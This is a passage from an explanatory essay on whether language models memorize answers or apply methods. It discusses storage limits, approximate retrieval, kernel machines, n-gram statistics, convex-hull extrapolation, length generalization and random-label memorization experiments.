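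Developers commonly store each of a model's weights, also called parameters, in 16 bits. At that size, a model with 100 billion parameters can hold at most 1.6 × 10¹² bits, but the weights also have to encode grammar and everything else the model needs to produce text. If a quarter of that capacity, or 4 bits per parameter, is available for stored material, the model can store up to 4 × 10¹¹ bits, or 50 gigabytes.

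The table below compares that with several things the model might have to store. It assumes 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, for a test question with its worked answer. For addition, it counts only the answers, because a question's position in the list can identify it. For the corpus, it counts the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining, assuming four characters per token and compression to one bit per character.

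| What the model would store | Bits needed | Compared with 4 × 10¹¹ bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 test questions with worked answers | 8 million | 0.002% |
| All sums of two numbers of up to three digits | 11 million | 0.003% |
| All sums of two numbers of up to five digits | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 45% |
| All sums of two numbers of up to six digits | 2.1 × 10¹³ | about 50 times too big |
| The training corpus | 2.4 × 10¹³ | about 60 times too big |
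| All sums of two numbers of up to ten digits | 3.5 × 10²¹ | about 9 billion times too big |

Using all 16 bits per parameter would quadruple the available space, but the items in the table that were too big to fit still wouldn't fit. On these assumptions, the model can keep less than 2% of its training text in recoverable form, so it can't be a searchable copy of its corpus.

There are 10²⁰ ordered pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, and each sum takes 35 bits to store. A model that used all of its available space for a list of answers could store about 11 billion of them, or one in every 9 billion sums. If the model correctly adds two numbers drawn at random, it is therefore extremely unlikely to have looked up the sum in a list of whole answers. A few more correct answers would practically rule this out.

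Training data also limits how many sums a model could have memorized. Even if each of the 5.9 trillion tokens had been a complete, different sum of two ten-digit numbers, the corpus would have covered only about one in 17 million possible pairs. But this argument requires the numbers to be random, because a person asked to make up a ten-digit number might well type 1234567890, which appears all over the web.

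A model could store the list more compactly, but a version short enough to fit and still right for every pair would amount to a procedure for adding, as with the formula for the baker's problem. That procedure might well contain small tables, such as one for the 100 possible pairs of digits, which children learn for column addition. The storage argument rules out only a list of complete sums, and doesn't show what circuits inside models do with small tables.

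In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, the physicist Kang-Sin Choi (2026) builds a general definition on the same contrast. A system memorizes if its description gets longer as it produces more outputs, and it knows a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs grows without limit. Choi argues that a finite rulebook that can answer every multiplication problem must contain a method, because there are infinitely many problems and a finite list can't include them all.

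This distinction is clear, but it gives odd results for finite machines. An electronic circuit built to add numbers of a fixed length doesn't know addition by this definition, because a circuit for longer numbers would need more parts. Choi accepts that consequence. Real language models also fail eventually as numbers get longer, so none reaches the infinite limit either, although Choi allows that a large enough range will do in practice. The proposal is useful mainly because it suggests testing how a model's accuracy changes as the set of possible problems outgrows anything it could have stored.

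### When the answers would fit

The storage argument doesn't rule out memorization on most of the tests that people argue about. A thousand leaked questions with worked answers take up 0.002% of the space in the example, so the model could hold 50,000 tests of that size. A complete table of three-digit sums fits almost as easily. If a model scores well on a fixed public test, the fact that Block's machine is larger than the universe doesn't show that the score is genuine, because the test is the kind of known list that Shieber's memorizer could prepare for.

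For the same reason, the size of a subject does not by itself rule out memorization. There may be more possible mathematics problems than any model could store, but if a test contains only 500 of them and they were on the web before training, a model needs to have stored only those 500. Anyone who cites the impossibility of a complete table has to show that the test items were drawn from a large set in a way that could not have been predicted when the training data was collected.

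Researchers can test whether a model relies on a lookup table by withholding a whole region of possible inputs from training. The board game Othello is convenient for this because the first player has exactly four opening moves. A researcher could train a model on written records of games but leave out every game that starts with one of the four. This removes a quarter of the tree of possible games. The researcher could then check whether the model continues games that start with the missing move legally. A table of the recorded games has no entry for these, however much storage it has. A model that relied on such a table would therefore have to guess, while a model that kept track of which pieces were on which squares could continue these games about as well as the others.

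In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman asks whether language models work entirely by memorization and "stochastic table look-up", in which the output depends partly on chance, or partly by processing internal representations, as people and animals do. He argues that in some key cases lookup fails to explain the models' behaviour and representations do explain it.

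Yetman sets conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must be able to use that information. Someone who only soaks up spilled milk with a map of Toronto isn't using the map's information about the city's streets. Using the information must also make robust behaviour possible, meaning behaviour that would survive small changes in the circumstances, including changes the system never meets. Finally, the state must be part of the mechanism that causes the behaviour.

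In the Othello example, a pattern of activity inside the model that matched the positions of the pieces would also have to affect which moves the model chose. If a researcher changed the pattern to match a different board, the model should start making moves that are legal on that board. There is no reason to expect this of a table of game records, because it stores whole sequences of moves and has no separate record of the position that could be changed.

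The missing-branch test and Yetman's conditions therefore support each other. Success on the withheld games would show that the model was not fetching complete games, but it might still have reused fragments, since the same arrangement of pieces in one corner can arise after any of the four openings. Altering the model's internal state would help show whether it was following the board or matching such fragments. No calculation of storage space can exclude the remaining version of the lookup view, in which retrieval is inexact and stored fragments can be adapted to new cases.

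## The view that language models reason by approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati thinks language models do approximate retrieval (*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, 2024). Unlike a database, which indexes its records and returns them exactly, a language model has no records to return. It rebuilds a likely continuation of the prompt word by word, using what its weights retain from similar training texts. His account doesn't require an impossibly large lookup table with an entry for every question.

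He describes models as "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram is a run of *n* tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next token by counting what followed the previous *n* − 1 tokens in its corpus. The GPT-3.5 model behind the original ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 tokens, so he calls it roughly a 3,001-gram model. But hardly any run of 3,000 tokens occurs twice, so a model can't predict by counting exact matches and has to treat different texts as alike.

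On this view, a language model can write a paragraph that nobody has written before because it mixes material from many sources, and this mixing also causes it to misquote documents and make up facts.

### How retrieval could pass for planning

Kambhampati works on automated planning. A planning program must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, and each action must be possible at the point where it is taken. In Blocks World, a standard test, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. A conventional planner searches for a solution while keeping track of where the blocks are. Kambhampati sees nothing in how language models are built or used to suggest that they search like this.

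Language models can seem to plan even if they can't, because planning takes both general knowledge and the ability to assemble it into a workable plan, and models can supply the knowledge alone. A model asked for a wedding plan will mention the venue, the caterer and the invitations, as many web pages do. People rarely follow such a plan to the letter, so they are unlikely to notice if two of its steps conflict. Kambhampati argues that many papers reporting planning ability either used tasks where conflicts between steps didn't matter or left people to resolve them.

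GPT-4 solved about 30% of the Blocks World problems that Subbarao Kambhampati's group gave it. To find out whether it was planning or retrieving, the group disguised the names of the objects and actions, and GPT-4's performance fell sharply. Kambhampati compares the difficulty of telling planning from retrieval to the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may have tested reasoning when it was first asked but now mostly shows who has studied lists of interview questions.

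### Training against a checker

Kambhampati's early tests predate reasoning models, which write long passages of intermediate text before they answer. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems makes these models much better at planning and mathematics. In 2024 he argued that fine-tuning a model on solved planning problems would only turn planning into retrieval, and he now explains reasoning models in a similar way.

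In *Position*, a paper about how to interpret the text a model generates before its answer, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) start from a system in which a model proposes solutions and a separate program checks them. Reinforcement learning moves some of that checking into the model, which they describe as compiling the checker's signal into the model's weights.

The reversed baker's question gives the day's takings and asks for the morning's sales. Suppose a model at first answers it correctly in one attempt out of eight. After training on thousands of similar problems, the model may get such questions right the first time, and on Kambhampati's account it does so by retrieving steps that a checker has approved. This training works only if the model already guesses right sometimes.

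Kambhampati also denies that the intermediate text records reasoning. His group examined small models trained to imitate the written steps of search algorithms, and found that a significant fraction of the steps were invalid, sometimes even when the answer was right. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), his lab also replaced correct intermediate text with incorrect or irrelevant text without making a model worse at a formal reasoning task. He compares the text to the words people mumble to jog their memory. He places what the models do "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching.

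These experiments are good evidence that a model's text is an unreliable record of how it reached its answer. They are weaker evidence for retrieval, since the model could work out an answer through internal steps that the text doesn't describe. Quanta Magazine also mentions a study in which strings of dots worked in place of readable intermediate text. Dots are unlikely to cue any particular memory, so the result supports the idea that extra tokens let the model do more computation at least as well as it supports the idea that they work as memory cues.

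Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, rejects Kambhampati's account and told the magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would. He pointed to the chain of thought OpenAI released in May 2026 with its solution to an open mathematical problem. That release was a rewritten summary, so outsiders can't use it to check his claim.

### What makes retrieval approximate

Yetman illustrates approximate retrieval with a toy program that translates English into French. An exact translator has a list that pairs "cat" with "chat" and "kitten" with "chaton". It can't translate "kitty", which isn't on the list. An approximate translator breaks each word into overlapping pairs of letters. "Kitten" becomes *ki, it, tt, te, en*, and "kitty" becomes *ki, it, tt, ty*. Since "kitty" shares three pairs with "kitten" and none with "cat", the program translates it as "chaton". Programmers call this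 kind of storage a fuzzy hash table, which puts inputs with similar features into the same bucket and gives them similar outputs.

We can measure the similarity of two words as the number of letter pairs they share divided by the number of different pairs across both words. For "kitty" and "kitten" this is 3/6, or 0.5. "Mitten" (*mi, it, tt, te, en*) shares four of six pairs with "kitten", a similarity of 0.67. The program therefore gives "mitten" the translation of "kitten", based on a closer match than the one that led it to translate "kitty" correctly.

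An approximate retrieval account has to specify what the system stores, how it measures similarity and how it turns the closest matches into an output. If all three are fixed in advance, the account predicts particular mistakes as well as successes. Kambhampati's description of language models does not specify a measure of similarity.

### Are all trained networks similarity machines?

A theorem by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos seems to supply that measure for every neural network. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, compares networks with an older type of program that stores training examples and matches each new input against them. A kernel is the function such a program uses to score the similarity of two inputs. The program's output is a weighted sum:

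*y* = *a*₁*K*(*x*, *x*₁) + … + *a*ₘ*K*(*x*, *x*ₘ) + *b*

Here *x* is the new input, *x*₁ to *x*ₘ are the training examples, *K* is the kernel, the weights *a* determine how much each example counts, and *b* is a constant. Domingos proved that a network's output takes this form if it is trained by gradient descent, the usual method of repeatedly adjusting the network's weights to reduce error, and if the adjustments are infinitely small. In his version, *b* is the network's output for *x* before training.

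The proof follows the network's answer to *x* through training. Each adjustment is a sum of contributions from the training examples. A contribution from example *x*ᵢ changes the answer to *x* a lot if both answers depend on the network's weights in similar ways, and very little if they don't. Adding up all these changes gives the formula. The gradient ∇*y*(*x*) lists how much the answer to *x* would change if each of the network's weights increased slightly, and the kernel adds up the match between two gradients over the course of training:

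*K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) = ∫ ∇*y*(*x*) · ∇*y*(*x*ᵢ) d*t*

Domingos concludes that a network's weights are in effect its training examples laid on top of one another. He thinks this explains why networks often fail on inputs far from any training example, and he doubts that they discover new ways to represent data.

A model with a single weight shows why the formula doesn't establish this. Suppose the model predicts a baker's takings as *y* = *wx*, where *x* is the number of loaves sold. It starts with *w* = 0 and trains on one example, in which 10 loaves bring in 30 dollars. Training moves *w* to 3, so the model predicts 42 dollars for 14 loaves. The kernel formula gives the same result. The similarity of 14 and 10 is their product, 140, the example's weight is 0.3, and 140 × 0.3 = 42. For 1,000 loaves, the similarity is 10,000 and the prediction is 3,000 dollars. We can describe this model as comparing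 each order with one remembered sale, but it also multiplies the number of loaves by the price, which gives the right answer for an order of any size.

Inputs that look very different can also count as similar in Domingos's sense. He points out that the peaks of a wave may be far apart and still count as similar, because the model's output varies in the same way at each peak. Likewise, two problems with no words in common could count as similar because the network solves them by the same method.

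Domingos's formula also faces technical objections. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* that the weights *a* in a true kernel machine are the same for every input, but in Domingos's formula they change with the input. He acknowledges this in a remark after the proof. Bell, Geyer and colleagues also found that the adjustments developers make in practice are too large to follow his smooth path closely. They derived an exact formula for networks that sort inputs into classes, but using it requires the network's weights from every step of training. A finished network keeps only the last set, so it can't be making this comparison with its training examples when it answers.

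Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, tested what the theorem implies by training networks to fill in a shape from its outline. A simple method works for any shape: go along each row and switch between "outside" and "inside" at every border. A standard image network was almost perfect on shapes like those in its training data but failed on a more intricate one. They then trained a small network, designed to be able to carry out the correct method, on single rows with 10 border points. It made almost no errors on rows with 20. Slightly different designs failed to learn the method. Domingos's formula applies approximately both to the networks that learned the method and to those that didn't, so we can't use it to determine which kind a language model is.

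### How far n-gram rules match a model

Researchers have also measured how much of a model's behaviour simple counting can reproduce. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a small language model with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. For each word the model predicted in new stories, he looked for the counting rule that best matched its prediction. The rules use up to seven preceding tokens, and each rule can keep a token, ignore it or accept any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts which words followed "the [any word] dog" in the training stories.

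The table shows how often a rule's top choice matched the model's in 100 stories that were not in the training data. The fixed rule always uses the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training data. In the other columns, Nguyen chose the best rule separately for each prediction.

| Preceding tokens available | Fixed rule | Best rule using unbroken runs | Best rule of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
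| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 48.7% | 52.2% | 54.3% |
| 5 | 54.6% | 61.5% | 68.8% |
| 7 | 56.7% | 65.6% | 78.0% |

With another way of choosing the closest rule, the match rose to 79%, and for a larger model trained on Wikipedia it was 68%. These figures are weaker support for approximate retrieval than they look, because with seven tokens there are 378 rules to choose from, and Nguyen chose among them after seeing what the model predicted. He says this describes the model's predictions without explaining them, since the rules don't determine which one will fit next. The fixed rule, which was not chosen this way, matched the model 57% of the time.

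Some of the agreement also comes from how predictable the stories are. The model predicted the actual next token about 70% of the time, and any two competent predictors will often agree on how a children's sentence continues. After "Roxy loved to", both the model and the best rule predicted "play", as most people probably would. Nguyen adds that the best models go well beyond such rules, for instance when they write a long rhyming poem about mathematics.

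Language models can behave like n-gram models without drawing on their training corpus. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) examined models that had to learn an artificial language from examples in the prompt. On a scale from 0 (identical predictions) to 1 (no overlap), the model's predictions differed by 0.21 from those of a 3-gram model that counted only the text in the prompt, and by 0.36 from the language's true probabilities. The model behaved much like a program that counts patterns in new material, which is a simple procedure but not recall of training text.

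### What the account rules out

The claim that a model reasons by approximate retrieval can become as hard to refute as the bare claim that it saw the question in training, because a flexible enough notion of similarity fits every result. The letter-pair translator avoids this problem because its notion of similarity is fixed, so we can predict that it will get "mitten" wrong. We could fix the error by making it match words by meaning, but then most of the work of translating would be finding which words mean the same thing, and "retrieval" would describe only the easy part.

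Yetman argues instead that even if language models do work like fuzzy hash tables, they still process representations, because the features they use to sort inputs are themselves learned representations. A program that judges grammar by matching sentences to stored patterns of syntax, for example, already represents syntax.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks retrieval rules out representation, but Kambhampati's view doesn't depend on that claim. The toy translator represents spelling and nothing about animals or gloves, which is why it gets "mitten" wrong. A language model could likewise represent a great deal about its input and still be unable to search for a plan.

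Defenders of approximate retrieval do better to frame the dispute as whether a model's success depends on how familiar the problem is. We can test this by making a problem less like anything in the training data while keeping it equally difficult. If the model retrieves, its accuracy should fall steeply, but if it applies a method, its accuracy should depend mainly on the number of steps and the size of the numbers. The baker's problem could become one about an invented object sold for an invented coin, with the same arithmetic. Kambhampati's disguised planning problems also do this, by changing the names but not the solution.

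Yetman describes two experiments that count against simple versions of the account. One, the Othello test, left a quarter of the possible games out of the training data. The model made legal moves 99.98% of the time on games drawn from the full range, compared with 99.99% for a model trained with no games left out. It was therefore not retrieving whole games, though it could still have reused fragments.

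In the other experiment, a model saw 60 numerical colour codes paired with their names, all from one part of the colour range, and then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. The researchers then shifted all the pairings together, so that the codes had the wrong names but the distances between colours stayed the same. These pairings were unlikely to be in any training text, yet the model scored 36%. When the researchers scrambled the pairings, it scored 13%. Familiarity with particular pairs made no visible difference, although the model was wrong more often than right in every condition. A defender of the retrieval view could say the model retrieved the general layout of colours and fitted the new names to it, but that is close to what Yetman means by using a representation.

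A modest effect of familiarity wouldn't settle the dispute, because people who know a method also make more mistakes when a problem looks strange. The test is even harder to apply to reasoning models, because training against a checker exposes them to huge numbers of synthetic problems. A type of problem that is rare on the web may therefore be very familiar to them, and outsiders usually can't find out whether it is.

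Kambhampati uses the term "inference horizon" for the limit of a reasoning model's training and its ability to follow steps. In his view, Apple researchers found that limit in 2025, when they reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on harder puzzles. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the collapse came from a quirk of training and that models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem. If the horizon is wherever a model starts to fail, no result could count against Kambhampati's account, because a better model would only move the horizon. Researchers who control a model's training could set the horizon beforehand, for example by training the model on plans of up to 10 steps and testing it on plans of 20. A sharp drop in accuracy beyond 10 steps would support Kambhampati, while steady accuracy would suggest that the model had learned a method for planning.

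## Interpolation and extrapolation in high-dimensional spaces

Sceptics often say that neural networks only interpolate, meaning that they do well on inputs between their training examples and badly on inputs beyond them. This is a weaker claim than saying a model stored its answers, since an input between two examples is still new. But it implies that a model can succeed only on problems that fall among similar ones in its training data.

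Gary Marcus made the charge in *Deep Learning* (2018), drawing on experiments from two decades earlier. He had trained simple networks on even numbers to repeat whatever number they received, and they failed on odd ones. Whether this is a failure to interpolate depends on how the network receives the numbers. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8. But in binary every even number ends in 0, so a network trained on even numbers would never have seen a 1 in the last place.

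The AI researcher François Chollet prefers the term "local generalization". As Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) explains in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Chollet thinks accuracy falls as inputs get further from the training examples, with no sharp cutoff.

### Direct fit

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, accept that networks interpolate and argue that this is often enough. They use "direct fit" to mean adjusting millions of parameters to millions of real-world examples without modelling the rules that produced them. They think brains work this way too.

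In one demonstration, a network trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with inputs between −5 and 5, predicted new points in that range as well as the true formula did, but failed between 5 and 15. This is what one would expect of the most common type of network, which computes a surface made of flat pieces joined together, as Freeborn (2026) explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. Because the number of pieces is finite, the surface continues in a straight line far enough from the training data, and a straight line can't follow a wave.

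Hasson and colleagues then replaced the wave outside the original range with an arbitrary curve that no simple formula describes. They retrained the network on 30,000 points between −15 and 15, and it predicted new points well across the whole range. Someone who had worked out the sine formula from the first set of points would have made wrong predictions outside the original range.

Their practical example is a face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. It recognises people who were not in its training data, and scores between 95% and 99% on common tests. They expect that the same network would do worse on East Asian faces if its developers had trained it only on Western ones.

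Direct fit depends on examples that densely cover the possible inputs, and dense coverage quickly becomes impossible as the number of dimensions grows. The face network summarises each image in 128 numbers. Even if we only distinguish high from low values of each number, there are 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Two hundred million images could cover every combination of at most 27 of those numbers. Dense sampling can therefore work only if real faces occupy a tiny part of the space. Hasson and colleagues accept this, and their first requirement for direct fit is that the world has structure.

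### What counts as "between"

For two training inputs, *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) calls a prediction an interpolation if its input lies on the straight line between them, and an extrapolation if the input lies on that line beyond either one.

The usual way to extend this to many inputs is the convex hull. If the training examples were pins in a board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all. Every point in it is a weighted average of the pins, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

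Suppose a model trains on three versions of the baker's problem: 10 morning loaves at 2 dollars, 50 at 2 dollars and 10 at 6 dollars. On a chart of loaves against price, these are the corners of a triangle. A problem with 20 loaves at 3 dollars lies inside the triangle because it equals half of the first example plus a quarter of each of the others. A problem with 40 loaves at 5 dollars lies outside, although both numbers are within the ranges the model has seen.

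Learning theorists also say a model "interpolates" when it has zero error on its training set. This sense of the word does not depend on where new inputs lie.

### Why nearly every new point lies outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of any realistic training set. If so, successful networks routinely extrapolate, contrary to the sceptics' charge that they only interpolate.

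Most of the volume of a high-dimensional object is near its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, only about 0.003% of the volume is deeper than a tenth of the radius. A finite sample leaves gaps near the surface, and new points tend to fall into them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concluded that data with many independent dimensions require extrapolation even if the test and training examples come from the same source.

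Balestriero and colleagues rely on a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about *N* random points in a *d*-dimensional ball. As Balestriero's team states it, when *d* is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the *N* points if *N* is less than 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and almost certainly inside if *N* is greater. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

The first half of this statement is correct, but the second is not. Bárány and Füredi asked whether every point in the sample is a corner of the hull. Somewhat above the threshold, at least one of the *N* points almost certainly lies inside the hull of the others, but any particular new point will still very probably fall outside. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives the number of points needed for the hull to fill most of the space. It is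 roughly *d*^(*d*/2) for a ball and 2.139^*d* for a solid cube, or about 10¹⁰⁰ and 10³³ in 100 dimensions, so the correction strengthens the argument.

The theorem assumes that points are spread evenly through a ball. Images are not distributed this way, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested handwritten digits, small colour photographs and the larger photographs of ImageNet. They kept only part of each image, or shrank it, and found that the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of pixel values grew. The share was negligible well before the images reached full size.

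They then repeated the test on learned features, the 512 numbers that a network trained on ImageNet computes for each image. The table shows the share of test images inside the convex hull of the training images when they kept only a few randomly chosen features.

| Features kept | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
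| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

A point inside the hull for all 512 features is also inside the hull for any 30 of them, so the shares of points inside the hull can't be higher for the full set than for the 30.

### A simple bound

We can get a feeling for these results from a weaker condition than being inside the hull, which is that each coordinate of the new point lies between the lowest and highest values in the training set. Suppose there are *N* training points and the coordinates are independent and continuous. On one coordinate, the new value is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *N* + 1 values. It is the lowest with probability 1/(*N* + 1) and the highest with the same probability, so it lies within the observed range with probability (*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1). For all *d* coordinates, the probability is

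((*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1))^*d*

Suppose a new point comes from the same distribution as 1,000 training points, and its coordinates are independent. The probability that it falls within the training range on every coordinate is about 0.14 for 1,000 coordinates and about 2 in a billion for 10,000. The convex hull of the training points lies inside the box defined by these ranges, so the probability of falling inside the hull is even smaller.

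New points start to fall inside the box with much less training data than they need to fall inside the hull. In 10,000 dimensions, a new point has an even chance of lying within the box with about 29,000 training points, and a 98% chance with a million. The number of training points needed to make a new point likely to lie within the hull grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so with a million points nearly every new point would be within range on every coordinate but still outside the hull.

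The calculation also shows that a new point can count as an extrapolation even if it is only slightly outside the range of the training data. With 1,000 training points and 10,000 coordinates, a new point is out of range on about 20 coordinates on average. If the values are spread evenly, the gap at each end of a coordinate's observed range averages only a thousandth of the full range. In an image, this might mean that a few pixels are slightly brighter than in any training image, which nobody would expect to make the image harder to recognise.

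### Replies to the hull argument

Critics of the hull argument reply that real data do not fill the spaces we record them in. A photograph of a face may contain 100,000 pixel values, but most settings of those values would look like static. On this view, realistic images lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, and we should use positions along that surface to judge whether a new image lies between training images.

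The straight line joining two neighbouring points on a circle cuts inside the circle, so a new point on the arc between them lies outside the convex hull of the data. But the angle alone locates a point on the circle, and the new point's angle lies between those of its neighbours. Balestriero and colleagues ran simulations with curves of this kind and found that new points still fell outside the hull, because the chance of landing inside it depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. They take this to show that new points need not be interpolations even when the data are low-dimensional, while their critics think it shows that the hull uses the wrong coordinates.

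Bonnasse-Gahot trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, then trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer to between 2 and 16 and then reconstruct them. If the original network classified images just as well from the reconstruction, the compressed version had kept the information needed for classification. Eight numbers were enough, and sometimes four. With so few dimensions, nearly all the test images fell inside the convex hull of the training data.

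Compression may also create this result. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the others, and ran them through eight popular methods for drawing such data in two dimensions. In the drawings, many corners appeared to lie among the rest. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly addresses this concern, because it shows that the bottleneck kept the information the network used. But a bottleneck of 16 numbers also preserved accuracy, and with it only about half of the test images fell inside the hull. Whether test images fall inside the hull therefore depends on how many dimensions the researcher chooses to keep.

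Using the 16-number version, he also compared two predictors of whether a network would classify a test image correctly: whether the image lay inside the hull, and how far it was from the nearest training image. Distance accounted for most of the predictive power, and the effect of the hull was unreliable. Better networks placed new images closer to the training images. He concludes that the networks interpolate in Chollet's local sense.

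This is good evidence that nearness matters for small image classifiers, but training determines which inputs are near each other inside a network. As with Domingos's kernel formula, two problems may be close because the network solves them by the same method. Accuracy that falls with distance is therefore consistent with both retrieving memorized examples and applying a method.

The hull is even less informative for text. We can record each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks its place in the vocabulary, and a text as a series of these lists. Averaging different texts always leaves fractions somewhere, so no text is a weighted average of others, and any text missing from a corpus is outside that corpus's hull. Changing 14 loaves to 15 would count as extrapolation, and so would the reworded problem about the florist, so a model's ability to extrapolate in this sense would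 not impress a sceptic.

Sceptics usually think of interpolation in terms of distance between tasks. Millière and Buckner define it as prediction in regions of "the input/task space" that the training data supports well, under an appropriate notion of similarity. This definition matches common usage but leaves the notion of similarity open, and the two sides rarely agree on one. Freeborn regards the dispute as a "proxy battle" over whether networks understand anything, in which each side measures something easier to measure than understanding.

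### Problems longer than any in training

Extrapolation is easier to define when problems differ in length. In a test of length generalization, researchers train a model on short problems and test it on longer ones of the same kind. Suppose a model learns to add numbers of up to five digits and then has to add ten-digit numbers. The new numbers are larger than any in training, they have digits in places that were always empty, and adding them takes more steps. They fall outside the training data under every definition of "between", whereas the definitions disagreed in the example of the odd numbers.

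The test also distinguishes a model that applies a method with occasional slips from one whose ability doesn't extend beyond its training data. If a model gets each column of a sum right 99% of the time, it should be right on about 95% of five-digit sums, 90% of ten-digit sums and 82% of twenty-digit sums. If it scores 95% at five digits and almost nothing at six, slips cannot explain the drop. The cause might still be narrow. For example, the network may never have learned to read the sixth place, just as Marcus's networks never learned to handle the last binary digit.

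*Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance* (2019) describes a careful version of such a test for small networks designed to do arithmetic, varying the size of the numbers instead of their length. A network might train on numbers between 1 and 2 and be tested on numbers between 2 and 6. The experimenters save the network at many points during training and use fresh examples from the training range to choose which version to report, so they can't favour one that happens to do well on the larger numbers.

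Some networks pass tests of this kind. For example, some of the shape-filling networks of Courtois and colleagues handled rows with twice as many border points as those in training. Millière and Buckner describe a more recent result about grammar, by Ahuja and colleagues in 2025. Models trained only on text in which verbs stand next to their subjects, as in "the keys are", still chose the correct verb form in new sentences where many words came between the two. The training text fitted a cruder rule equally well, that the verb should match the nearest noun, but this rule gives the wrong answer after "the keys to the cabinet".

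These results refute the claim that neural networks can never handle inputs longer than those they trained on. But they come from small models and narrow tasks, and similar designs have failed, which suggests that success depends on details of the network. The test is much harder to run on a commercial language model, because outsiders don't know the length of the longest sum in its training data.

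### Geometry and memorization

The hull argument refutes one simple account of how networks succeed, in which each new input lies among the training inputs and the network averages their answers, but it doesn't rule out retrieval. A program could store every training image and label each new image by copying the label of the closest one. Nearly all of the new images would lie outside the hull, and the program would still label many of them correctly.

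A problem inside the hull also isn't necessarily easy to answer from memory. The 8,000 versions of the baker's problem differ in the morning loaves, the afternoon multiple and the price. The eight problems that combine the lowest and highest values are the corners of a box, and all the others lie inside their hull. A lookup table of the eight answers would fail on the remaining 7,992 problems. A program that blended the eight answers in the right proportions would get every problem right, because the formula *N*(1 + *k*)*p* rises in a straight line as any one of its numbers increases. That program would be interpolating in the strictest sense, but finding and applying the proportions would take at least as much arithmetic as using the formula.

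## Experiments on whether memorization and generalization compete

Experiments over the past decade have shown that the link between memorizing training data and generalizing badly is much weaker than statisticians traditionally thought. Statisticians treated exact fitting, or zero error on the training set, as a warning sign because real data contain errors and coincidences. A model flexible enough to match every training example has probably learned some of these along with the real pattern, but this doesn't always ruin its predictions. Proof that a language model memorizes is therefore not enough to show that it generalizes badly.

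### The classical expectation

Suppose we plot ten days of a baker's sales against the temperature. A straight line will miss most of the points slightly. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all ten, but it may swing wildly between them and predict tomorrow's sales badly, which statisticians call overfitting.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews the theory behind this expectation. The capacity of a type of model is roughly how well it can fit any possible training sample, including a meaningless one. If capacity is low enough for the amount of data, a model's error on its training set is probably close to its error on new data. Models with too little capacity miss real patterns, so the textbook advice was to choose an intermediate capacity. But the theory only gives conditions under which the two errors will probably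 be close. It doesn't show that high-capacity models must predict badly, although many people expected them to.

### Networks that can memorize anything

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the expectation on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. They trained several networks on the correct labels, then the same networks on random labels, so one cat might be labeled a truck and the next a ship. Random labels contain no pattern that carries over to new photographs, so a network can fit them only by memorizing. The table shows results for training without the usual safeguards against overfitting.

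| Network | Training labels | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (image network) | correct | 100% | 86% |
| Small Inception | random | 100% | 10% |
| Small AlexNet (image network) | correct | 100% | 76% |
| Small AlexNet | random | 99.8% | 10% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | correct | 100% | 52% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | random | 100% | 10% |

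Guessing would score 10%. A larger network fitted 95% of a million random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

Each network could memorize nearly all of its training set, yet when trained on correct labels it did far better than chance on new photographs. We therefore can't infer from a network's capacity to memorize whether it has also learned something general. We can't infer this from a near-perfect training score either, because the networks had one whether or not the labels were correct. Likewise, a language model with enough storage for all the answers to a public test may also have learned how to work them out.

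*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training a network to memorize random labels sometimes helped it learn from new images afterwards, though under other conditions it hurt.

### Patterns before noise

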